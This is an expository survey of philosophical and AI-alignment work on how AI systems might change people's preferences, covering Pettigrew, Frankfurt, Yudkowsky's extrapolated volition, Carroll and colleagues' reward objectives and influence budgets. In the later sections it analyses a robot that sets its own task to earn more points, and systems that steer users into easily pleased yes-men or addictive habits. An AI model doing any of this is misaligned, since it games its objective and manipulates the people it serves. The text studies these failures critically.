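Choosing between earlier and later preferences first requires establishing that they changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how steady people's moral judgements are over several days. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and past violent crimes.

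Participants answered 60 such questions per session, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

On average, these people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. They were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when the facts were more evenly split. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

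The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers sorted participants by how steady their answers and fitted models were, and found 147 people who were steady on both counts and 153 who were unsteady on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. For that group, the errors also tended to grow as the training data aged.

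The study gives no general support for always using people's latest answers. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour their later answers, or they may have been tired and taken short cuts, which would favour the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues say that the choice between earlier and later answers depends on why people changed, and that a record of choices, even one collected over several sessions, does not contain the reason. They recommend asking people to explain their judgements.

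The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, and the study lasted two weeks at most, so it provides little evidence about slower changes in preferences. Their answers shifted even though nobody was trying to influence them, so a company that saw a similar shift in a user's answers could not assume that its product had caused it.

### Adding up the selves

One option that Keswani and colleagues raise is to average the earlier and later preferences. That works well if a person's answers just vary around a settled view. It is harder to defend when the two selves really disagree, but one philosopher has built a theory of rational choice on the idea.

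Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that a person in this position should think of himself as a group made up of his past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of the group. Each self's rating of an option, u, gets a weight, w:

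value of an option = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the weights add up to 1, the result is a weighted average. The person then picks the option with the highest expected value. The theory gives no self a veto, so it avoids both Derek's fate and Bob's manufactured contentment.

The answer depends on how much weight the AI gives to a person's preferences at different times. Suppose Ruth takes a dopamine agonist for restless legs and starts gambling. Before taking the drug, she would have rated a life of nightly gambling at −8. While taking it, she rates that life at +5, and after stopping, she rates it at −9.

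| | Before the drug | On the drug | After the drug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's rating | −8 | +5 | −9 | |
| Equal weights | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | −4 |
| Weighted by years | 1 | 10 | 2 | +24 in total |

If every self has an equal say, the gambling's average score is (−8 + 5 − 9) / 3 = −4, and the group rejects it. Weighting each self by how long it lasts also seems fair, since it treats every year of Ruth's life alike. But if she spends one year in the first state, ten in the second and two in the third, the weighted total is −8 + 50 − 18 = +24, and the group approves.

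With the other figures unchanged, the total becomes positive once Ruth has been on the drug for a little over five years. It is −1 at five years and +4 at six. The total rises only because she has spent more years approving of the gambling, much as a longer horizon gave Bob more steps as a conspiracy theorist. The gambling itself has not improved. An AI system that weighted selves by duration would have a reason to prolong any change that pleased people.

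Under Pettigrew's theory, instead of weighting her selves by years, Ruth could give more weight to those closer to her present self, but then the answer would depend on when she does the sum. If her present self gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each, gambling scores −6.8 before the drug and +2.3 while she is taking it, so her doctor would get opposite advice at those two times.

The ratings are open to dispute. As with Bob, it is unclear whether ratings made by different selves are in the same units, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers also disagree about adding up ratings over a life. Ruth's +5 might reflect a euphoria that inflates every score she gives. Paul's argument also implies that Ruth cannot know her later ratings before she takes the drug. Pettigrew would treat this as ordinary uncertainty, since she can estimate probabilities from what happened to other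 patients. That is a fair reply where there are records of earlier patients, as there are for dopamine agonists, but a new AI companion may have no earlier users to ask.

The theory can also give weight to values that a person abhors. Someone who expects that joining a political movement would make him cruel has to decide how much weight to give his cruel future self. He could give it none, and most people would want Ruth to do the same with the self that the drug produced. But he would be discounting a self because of what it values, and Ruth would be discounting one because of how it came about, and neither reason has to do with time.

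## Serving the preferences a person endorses on reflection

A person can disown a desire while she is acting on it. Sarah, whose dopamine agonist drove her to sell videos of sex acts online, said she knew the behaviour wasn't her. She had the urge and the objection to it at the same time, so choosing between her earlier and later preferences wouldn't resolve the conflict. An assistant built to serve the preferences people endorse would act on the objection.

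### The unwilling addict and the willing addict

Brown took the idea of second-order preferences from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it to explain how someone can do what he wants and still act against his will. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) observes that people usually have several desires at once and act on only some of them. They can also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

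Endorsing a desire is a stronger attitude than wanting to have it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. An AI system could easily miss this difference. For example, a novelist who tells a chatbot that she wants to feel the urge to play roulette is not asking it to open a betting account.

Frankfurt then imagines three people with the same addiction, who always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. He wants the drug and wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Both desires are his in the ordinary sense, but by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the desire for the drug. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his. The willing addict is delighted with his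 craving and would revive it if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win.

Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls what he does. They differ in how far their actions express who they are. A shop's records of their purchases would show no difference between them.

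A patient who takes semaglutide to be rid of a craving starts out much like the unwilling addict. If the drug works, she acts on the desire she wanted to act on. A compulsive gambler on ropinirole who hates the urge is also an unwilling addict, and her bets do not reflect the desires she endorses. Both drugs change what people want, but semaglutide weakened a desire the patient had disowned, while ropinirole produced one that the gambler disowns. Frankfurt's theory can therefore explain why people welcome semaglutide's effect and deplore ropinirole's.

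The theory is less useful when people have no opinion about their desires. Few people have asked themselves whether they want to want crisps. An assistant that served only endorsed preferences would have to ask them, or guess what they would say if they thought about it.

### What a better-informed person would want

Frankfurt sets no standard for the thinking behind a second-order volition. He allows that someone may form one on a whim, without serious thought about what is at stake. Alice, hungry and tired, could wholeheartedly want to act on her desire for the burger. Other philosophers have therefore asked what a person would want under better conditions than her actual ones.

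Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, and sees which of her desires fade. Nobody argues with her or praises her for a particular answer. A woman who has feared dogs since one bit her in childhood might lose the fear by repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite. If Alice did the same with the facts about her health and still wanted the burger, Brandt would have to count the desire as rational.

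Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) separates the person who knows the facts from the person whose good is in question. Railton describes Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest, while clear fluids would help. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to want. Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids, whatever Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself. The separation matters because knowledge changes what a person needs. For example, a tourist who knew every street wouldn't need a map, but she would want her lost self to carry one.

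David Lewis combined this approach with Frankfurt's in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that valuing something means desiring to desire it, so a thoughtful addict may desire his high without valuing it. On Lewis's account, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. Alice would have to picture in detail years of careful eating and years of burgers, and then ask which desire she wanted to have.

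### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed a far more ambitious idealisation as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

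The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how much this can differ from what someone asks for. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without his hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

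Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to be much less trustworthy than others, and offered three rough measures of the trouble:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. The AI might find that Fred would become either of two quite different people.
- **Muddle** is how far his wishes contradict each other. Fred might complain if he got a banana tomorrow and also complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is today. He would accept the news about box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly cleverer Fred incomprehensible.

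When spread (how unpredictable a person's reflective preferences are) and muddle (how much those preferences contradict each other) grow too large, the AI should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate the wishes of humanity as a whole and act where the extrapolated wishes agreed strongly. Those wishes could include replacing the procedure or switching it off, so he did not intend the programmers' first design to be permanent.

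He was less sure whether anyone living today should be able to veto the outcome. One option was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and approve or reject it. But a Last Judge could reject a better world for bad reasons, just as someone from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been appalled by marriages between black and white people.

The theories differ in what they improve about the person and in what finally settles the matter:

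| | What is idealised | What has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Nothing | The desire the person wants to be moved by |
| Brandt | Her information, and how vividly she attends to it | Her desires as they stand afterwards |
| Railton | Her knowledge and reasoning | What her informed self would want her actual self to want |
| Lewis | How fully she imagines the options | What she would then desire to desire |
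| Yudkowsky | Everyone's knowledge, thinking, character and development together | The wishes on which people's extrapolated selves agree |

### Looking for endorsement in behaviour

A company cannot put a million users through Brandt's exercise, so it has to use evidence it can collect to estimate what they would endorse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why time spent on a platform is poor evidence. They model the user as having an impulsive mind, which takes the next item whenever it appeals, and a forward-looking mind, which judges whether the time is well spent. The forward-looking mind cannot end the session while the next item still appeals to the impulsive one.

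Suppose someone opens a video app to check one thing. Each video is worth one unit less to her considered self than whatever else she would be doing, and each has a probability p of luring her into another. If she starts with one video, the average number she watches is

1 / (1 − p)

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the average session from 2 videos to 10, and her loss grows from 2 units to 10. The company sees only that she stayed five times as long, which could also happen because the videos had become more worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could harm them by trusting engagement.

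Other behaviour is more informative. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates diners who would rather eat at a vegetarian café but give in to a doughnut shop when they get near it. A diner who doesn't foresee this takes the short route past the shop and ends up with a doughnut, while one who does takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A program that assumed people always choose what they want would conclude that the first diner preferred doughnuts. The paper's program allows for temptation, so it can infer that he preferred the café. By the same reasoning, an assistant could treat Alice's request to refuse future orders as evidence that she expects to be tempted and would prefer not to give in.

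People also decide whether to return to a platform. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) assume that worthwhile content keeps bringing people back for a long time, while merely gratifying content soon stops doing so. They show mathematically that a platform could use the timing of visits to tell the two apart, though they tested the method only on synthetic data. The assumption fails for compulsions. Lena, who was drawn into gambling by a mobile game, returns to it every night even though she hates the urge. Some of the women on dopamine agonists kept going back for years.

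### Asking people what they would endorse

Instead of inferring preferences from clicks, a platform can ask users what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users about individual posts in their feeds. Users did not prefer the political posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences would have reduced angry and hostile content, but it might also have shown people more posts from their own political side. Answering a quick question about a post takes a little more thought than clicking on it, but the answer is hardly the result of deep reflection.

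In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people, using open questions and difficult borderline cases, and then predict their judgements. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This is a modest version of what Brandt wanted, since participants learn something about their own preferences before anyone acts on them.

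Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) came closer to measuring endorsement in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and summarised the values behind each person's answer. Participants then looked at pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process. But participants' judgements about which values were wiser still reflected what they thought that day, after a conversation led by the chatbot. A skilful interviewer can bring out a view someone already had or suggest a new one, and a transcript may not show which happened.

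The deepest problem with inference is that behaviour alone, however good the data, cannot reveal both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Someone who gambles all night may want to gamble, or may want to save and be failing badly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which is true, so engineers have to decide in advance which behaviour to treat as a mistake. Evans and colleagues treated the doughnut as the mistake and the detour as the wiser choice. Most people would agree, but someone else might see the detour as needless anxiety about doughnuts.

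Developers make an assumption of this kind even when they use the standard formula for training on comparisons. Carroll and colleagues note that the formula treats a person's departures from her preferences as random errors. But temptation and flattery push many people in the same direction, so the reward model learns the resulting departures as preferences.

### When someone else produced the endorsement

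Frankfurt's theory counts the willing addict's craving as the addict's own, no matter who created it. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately caused the addiction. He concludes that both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on. That may be a sensible view of blame, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve the craving.

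A company could exploit this by making people want its product and also want to want it. The assistant that soothes Alice turns her from something like an unwilling addict into a willing one, and Frankfurt's test would give a system that relied on it no reason to act differently.

Second-order preferences can be suspect even when nobody planned them. Consider a man whose church taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to other men, and who longs to be rid of it. In Frankfurt's terms he is in the same position as the unwilling addict, yet many people would say that his attraction, and not his shame, reflects who he is. Gary Watson made the general point in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so it needs some further source of authority to be more than another competing desire.

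Frankfurt recognized that one could ask whether a person endorses her endorsement, and so on without end. He answers that a decisive commitment stops the series. A woman who wants without reservation to be moved by her desire to work has no further question to settle. But people can be just as decisive about a commitment they acquired through propaganda.

Theories that require good information handle many of these cases better. The man's shame may depend on a belief that gay men cannot live happy lives, and Brandt's exercise would expose him to the evidence that they do. A patient may want a smaller appetite only because an advertisement exaggerated the danger of her weight. In both cases, learning the facts could remove the second-order preference.

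Reflection may have less effect on Alice. She knows that burgers harm her health and no longer minds. Picturing a heart attack might revive her old worry, or it might not. If it doesn't, a defender of reflective preferences has to either accept her preference or object to how she acquired it, and objecting means giving up reflection as the only test.

### Different reflections, different answers

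It is also unclear whether a fully informed Alice would have only one answer. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing possible lives would require knowing each one from the inside, and that no one person could know them all that way. For instance, part of what it is like to live in an Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are like, and someone who has sampled every alternative cannot have that experience. If Alice tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones, but if she loses her memory between them, it is hard to see how she could compare them.

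Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can appreciate depends on their character. For example, one guest may enjoy a party that another finds exhausting. Nobody can have both guests' characters at once, so a person would have to change character to appreciate both experiences fully.

The order in which people learn things may also affect which preferences they endorse on reflection. A woman might become a nun if she read the mystics before she worked in a hospital, and a surgeon if she did these things the other way round. She would end up with the same information and could be glad of her choice either way, so she cannot tell from being glad which order was right. Asking which order she would endorse on reflection would not settle this unless she already knew which kind of reflection to trust.

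Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers would have to choose the first method of extrapolation. It would need to be good enough for the AI to work out which method people would prefer, and the AI would then adopt that one. Different first methods might lead to different final ones, which he could live with as long as each led to a good world. This is reasonable when many outcomes would be excellent, but less comforting when one version of a person would want what another would hate.

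Still, the versions often agree. Hardly any process of informed reflection would lead Lonnie to choose the milk, and few would lead a woman with £80,000 of gambling debts to endorse the urge that caused them. An assistant could act with some confidence in such cases and ask the person when plausible kinds of reflection gave different answers, as they probably would about Alice's burger.

### When the idealised self is a stranger

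Even if all the ways of reflecting agreed, the person they described might be so different from Alice that she would have no reason to listen to that person. Sobel raised the possibility that a fully informed self would see the ordinary self much as people see a life after severe brain damage, and might even conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead.

Railton can reply that the adviser's task is to say what would be good for the actual person, given that person's limits. A good doctor doesn't despise a patient for knowing less medicine. But this reply assumes that the adviser cares about the person, which full information doesn't guarantee. If Railton builds kindness into the adviser, he is idealising more than knowledge and reasoning.

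Yudkowsky responds by trusting distant selves less. He imagines that humanity's far-future selves have an 80 per cent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. A distant self's preferences would therefore carry more weight in deciding what to prevent than in deciding what to bring about.

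He sets a much stricter standard for friends. People are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering for someone else's good, so a friend should not go beyond what the person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him.

If an assistant followed that rule, it could remind Alice of her first request and her reason for it, then ask whether she still wanted the burger. If she said yes, it would order one. This is close to serving her present preferences once she is informed, and it does nothing to honor her earlier wish for someone to hold firm. Without the rule, the assistant could refuse her based on its guess about what she would want on reflection, and she would have no way to check whether the guess was correct.

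Yudkowsky did not think the rule for friends should apply to a very powerful AI. He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie explaining to Fred that his wish would kill him, then granting it because he angrily insisted. The more damage a system can do by obeying a person, the weaker the case for giving that person the final say. But a system that powerful can usually also do great damage by overruling people.

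### The privileged reward

Carroll and colleagues express the reflective view in their changing-reward model as the privileged-reward objective:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ\*), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

The parameter θ\* (theta-star) stands for the state of mind whose judgements the designers trust. Every step gets the score the person would give it in that state, even if she is never in it. The real-time, initial and final objectives all use states of mind the person passes through, but θ\* could be the state of mind of Lonnie-Plus or of one of Yudkowsky's extrapolated selves.

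This objective can give the answers that many people want about Bob and Diana, whose scores are identical. The designers can set θ\* to the ordinary Bob, so that the system leaves him alone, and to the energised Diana, so that the trainer nudges her off the couch. But they can't derive these choices from the formula. They know which states to pick only because they have already decided that conspiracy theories are bad for Bob and exercise is good for Diana.

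Designers can decide by hand which influences are acceptable in two small examples. But a social media feed might influence someone's hobbies, holidays and politics in the same afternoon, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could specify in advance which influences to allow.

The designers would also have to find out how the person would score things in state θ\*. They could try to correct the biases in her ordinary feedback, which requires knowing all of them. Or they could try to put her in the ideal state and ask her. Philosophers have described that state as fully informed, impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Designers cannot survey anyone in that state. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that every person has a single "true" reward function to find.

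Even with a well-chosen θ\*, the system can still change the person into someone else. If Derek's considered ambition is to be a poet, and θ\* represents only that ambition, he ends up as miserable as he did under the initial-reward objective. The designers could choose a θ\* that also accounts for his misery. But to do so, they would already have to know how to weigh his earlier dream of writing against his preferences once he has to write, which is the problem they needed to solve in the first place.

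Developers may end up with a θ\* without ever thinking about it. Training data usually mix judgements from many people in many moods, and the system cannot tell these apart. According to Carroll and colleagues, optimising any fixed mixture of these judgements amounts to serving a privileged reward, which may not match any participant's state of mind. They cite a finding that reward models trained on comparisons from people who disagree implicitly follow the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. The raters did not know that their comparisons were being used as votes, and no one had asked them whose considered judgement should prevail.

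## Judging how the change came about

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to criticize utilitarianism in *Sour grapes*, an essay first published in 1982. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster asked why we should judge what is just by people's wants when a lack of options may already have shaped those wants.

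Reflection may not help the fox, who could think calmly and still not want grapes. Some philosophers therefore judge a preference by its history. Suppose the assistant soothed Alice by falsely telling her that her illness had cleared up. Her new contentment would give it little reason to order burgers. If she had instead become content after learning from her doctor that she was being stricter than necessary, the assistant would have a good reason to order them.

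### Wanting only what is available

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it to fit the options she has. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach, but he also wrongly decides that they are sour. The harder case is a fox who knows they are sweet and has stopped wanting them anyway. Elster contrasts this fox, who did not plan the change, with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics do. He calls such training "character planning".

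Adaptation can look like learning. Elster's test is whether the preference changes back when the options do. Suppose a man prefers the city while he lives there, prefers the village after he moves to one, and prefers the city again after he moves back. He has probably been adapting, because anything he had learned about village life would have stayed with him.

A video app can put its users in the fox's position. Kanwal and Tran describe a recommender that shows more and more short, stimulating clips because people enjoy them immediately. Seeing more of them may leave users less interested in anything longer. The company could then truthfully say that its users prefer short clips.

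In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable water supply. They did not think of themselves as malnourished before a government programme began discussing these conditions with them. Afterwards they were far more discontented. Nussbaum judges the programme by a list of things that everyone should be able to have or do, such as being in good health. Judging it by the women's satisfaction would make it a failure. She doesn't object every time people adapt their desires to what is possible. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, eventually drop the idea and are probably better off.

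Serene Khader worries about the opposite mistake, of outsiders dismissing poor women's preferences too quickly. A woman who gives her husband the best food may be making a sensible bargain in a household she can't afford to leave. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She wants aid workers to work out with the women whether a preference meets these conditions. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more broadly and relies on the person's own appraisal of them. For example, a runner who takes up chess after a knee injury has adapted to the injury, but that doesn't make chess less worth playing.

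None of these three judges a preference by its history alone. Nussbaum and Khader also need a standard of what is good for people, and Bruckner needs the person's endorsement. They treat a preference's history more as a warning sign. Someone's saying she is content in terrible conditions is a reason to look more closely before taking her word for it.

### Two professors with the same values

Other philosophers give history a larger role. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines Ann, a professor who works extremely hard because she has long valued philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but spends more time on other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is happy about it.

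Frankfurt's theory treats the two women alike, because each acts on the desire she wants to act on. Mele thinks only Ann's devotion to philosophy is truly her own. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values and left her with new ones she couldn't easily shed.

John Christman proposed in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a desire be judged by whether the person would have resisted the process that produced it if she had paid attention to that process. Her judgment of the process counts only if she can reflect without self-deception and the process did not damage her ability to do so.

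This test gives sensible results for the drugs. A patient who takes semaglutide to quiet her thoughts about food knows roughly what it will do and wants that effect. Claire, who began looking for sex with strangers while taking ropinirole, would surely have resisted if she had seen what was happening.

In Beth's case, it is less clear whether to rely on her judgment from before or after the brainwashing. Beforehand she would have objected, but now she might watch a recording of the procedure and feel grateful. Christman's condition about reflection is supposed to deal with this, but the brainwashers could have left her reasoning intact and changed only what she cares about. Mele's account avoids the problem because it depends on what the brainwashers did, whatever Beth says about it afterwards.

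Both theories also have to explain the values people learn in childhood. Parents teach a child to be kind long before she can assess kindness, so nobody chooses her first values. Mele can answer that a small child has little ability to assess values, so there is little to bypass, and that a good upbringing builds this ability. The test is then whether she grows up able to question what her parents taught her. The same answer suggests that Beth's values could become her own. If she spent the next thirty years questioning and revising them, the brainwashing would be only a small part of their history.

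### Legitimate change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has brought this debate into AI alignment. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, argues that human values change, that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect them. An AI should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out systems that keep people as they are, like the one that kept Bob a conspiracy theorist.

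Ammann uses jazz in every example so that nobody can object to the new taste itself. Daniel suspects he is missing something, spends weeks listening attentively, and comes to love jazz. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to convert its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz, then becomes obsessed with it after a recommender shows a large number of videos about it.

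Ammann provisionally judges a change by how far people direct it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to stop. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody forced the change, but Finley wasn't looking for jazz, the feed was run to make money, and such feeds can become compulsive.

The criterion would forbid some changes that people might welcome, such as making everybody peaceful instantly at the press of a button. It also has trouble with changes that work only if people can't stop halfway. For example, someone entering a residential clinic for addiction may ask the staff to keep her car keys. The best reply is that she still directs the change, because she decided in advance when to give up control and for how long.

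Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise separate permissible changes from manipulation. They add the idea of a "preference-change preference", a preference about how one's preferences form. Priya wanted a news app to make her care more about politics, but she might still have objected if it did so by frightening her. Franklin and colleagues follow the philosopher Ben Colburn in objecting to hidden influences, because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, learning and character planning are acceptable, but inducing an addiction is not.

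They also challenge the common defence that nudges only influence behaviour and leave people free to choose. What people do shapes what they come to like, so a company that changes its customers' behaviour may be changing their preferences too.

The weakness of the proposal is that people's preferences about how their preferences change are also shaped by past influences. A cult could teach its members to welcome brainwashing. Franklin and colleagues say that designers must take such higher-order preferences into account, but their list of unacceptable methods needs a basis beyond the preferences people happen to have about methods.

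### A robot that can choose its own task

Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, has studied a related problem, in which an AI can affect what it is supposed to learn. He imagines a household robot that does not yet know whether its job is to cook or to wash. Entering one room makes the job cooking, and entering another makes it washing. Cooking two pizzas earns 1 point if the job is cooking, cleaning up some mud earns 0.5 if the job is washing, and each move subtracts 0.05.

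If the robot's job were always cooking, it could earn at most 0.95 points. But if it earns points according to whatever its job is at that moment, it can set the job to cooking, cook the pizzas, then set the job to washing and clean up the mud. This takes nine penalized moves and earns 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05 points. The robot is setting its job to whatever will earn points next, rather than learning what anyone wants.

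A system that aims to satisfy people, and can change them, may treat their minds as the robot treats the two rooms. To detect this, Armstrong considered rescaling the system's scores so that a different set of human preferences became the easiest to satisfy. People should end up with the same preferences as before if the system is only learning them, but not if it is steering people towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. The test fails because the system could turn people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men would be useful under almost any scoring, so rescaling would not expose the steering.

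### Three rules based on inaction

Another response is to use the preferences people would have had without the AI as a reference point, called the inaction baseline. Carroll and colleagues examine three objectives that use it.

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that point anyway:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

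P is the probability that the person would have had the preferences θ at step t if the AI had done nothing. A system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, because the preferences it gave him aren't used to score it.

The constrained objective uses the person's actual preferences at each step, like the real-time objective, but allows only policies that leave the development of those preferences alone:

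maximise Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), provided that P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | policy) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

The third objective permits influence, but only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is a policy's expected total score by the preferences θ. Carroll and colleagues call a policy that passes "unambiguously desirable". Among these policies, the system picks one that it could not improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

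They worked out what each rule recommends in their examples:

| | Natural shifts | Constrained | Unambiguous benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Diana, tired on the couch | Don't nudge her | Don't nudge her | Don't nudge her |
| Derek, who dreams of being a poet | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
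| A reader who could get news or clickbait | Clickbait | News | News |
| Charlie, who drinks too little water | Make him anxious | Leave him alone | Make him anxious |

All three protect Bob but leave Diana scrolling through bad news. The natural-shifts rule recommends clickbait because a reader who had seen only proper news would still trust the feed, and a trusting reader finds clickbait attractive. The system therefore keeps serving clickbait even after the actual reader has lost that trust.

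The constrained rule is safe but often useless, since it permits only inaction in most of these examples. The unambiguous-benefit rule is nearly as cautious. It also gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could produce, so the more persuasive the AI is, the more versions can block its actions. If the AI could turn Diana into someone who hated exercise in all circumstances, that version of her could block the nudge too.

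Charlie's case shows that unanimity does not guarantee a decent process. The system frightens him about dehydration so that he drinks the two units a day he wanted. Every possible Charlie approves, because each would rather drink two units than one. But each compares the outcomes with his own level of worry held fixed, so none of them counts the worry the system adds. Mele and Christman would both want to know how the system changed Charlie's mind, but the rule does not take this into account.

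### A budget for influence

Forbidding all influence is too strict for anything that teaches or advises, so Kanwal and Tran propose limiting it instead. They measure the gap at time t between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, and under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d is a measure of distance and E is an average over what might happen. They then set two limits, one on the total and one meant to control speed:

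Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

Suppose Priya's interest in politics would stay at 20 on a scale of 100 without her news app. The designers set B at 40 and δ at 10, and check the gap once a week for six weeks.

| | Gap in each week | Total (limit 40) | Largest gap (limit 10) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rises by 2 a week | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 42 | 12 | No |
| Interest jumps by 6 at once, then holds | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 6 | Yes |

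The limits allow the sudden change and forbid the gradual one because the second limit, as written, caps how far Priya is from the baseline at any time, not how fast she moves away from it. A limit on speed would have to cap how much the gap grows from one week to the next. A cap of 3, for example, would stop the jump.

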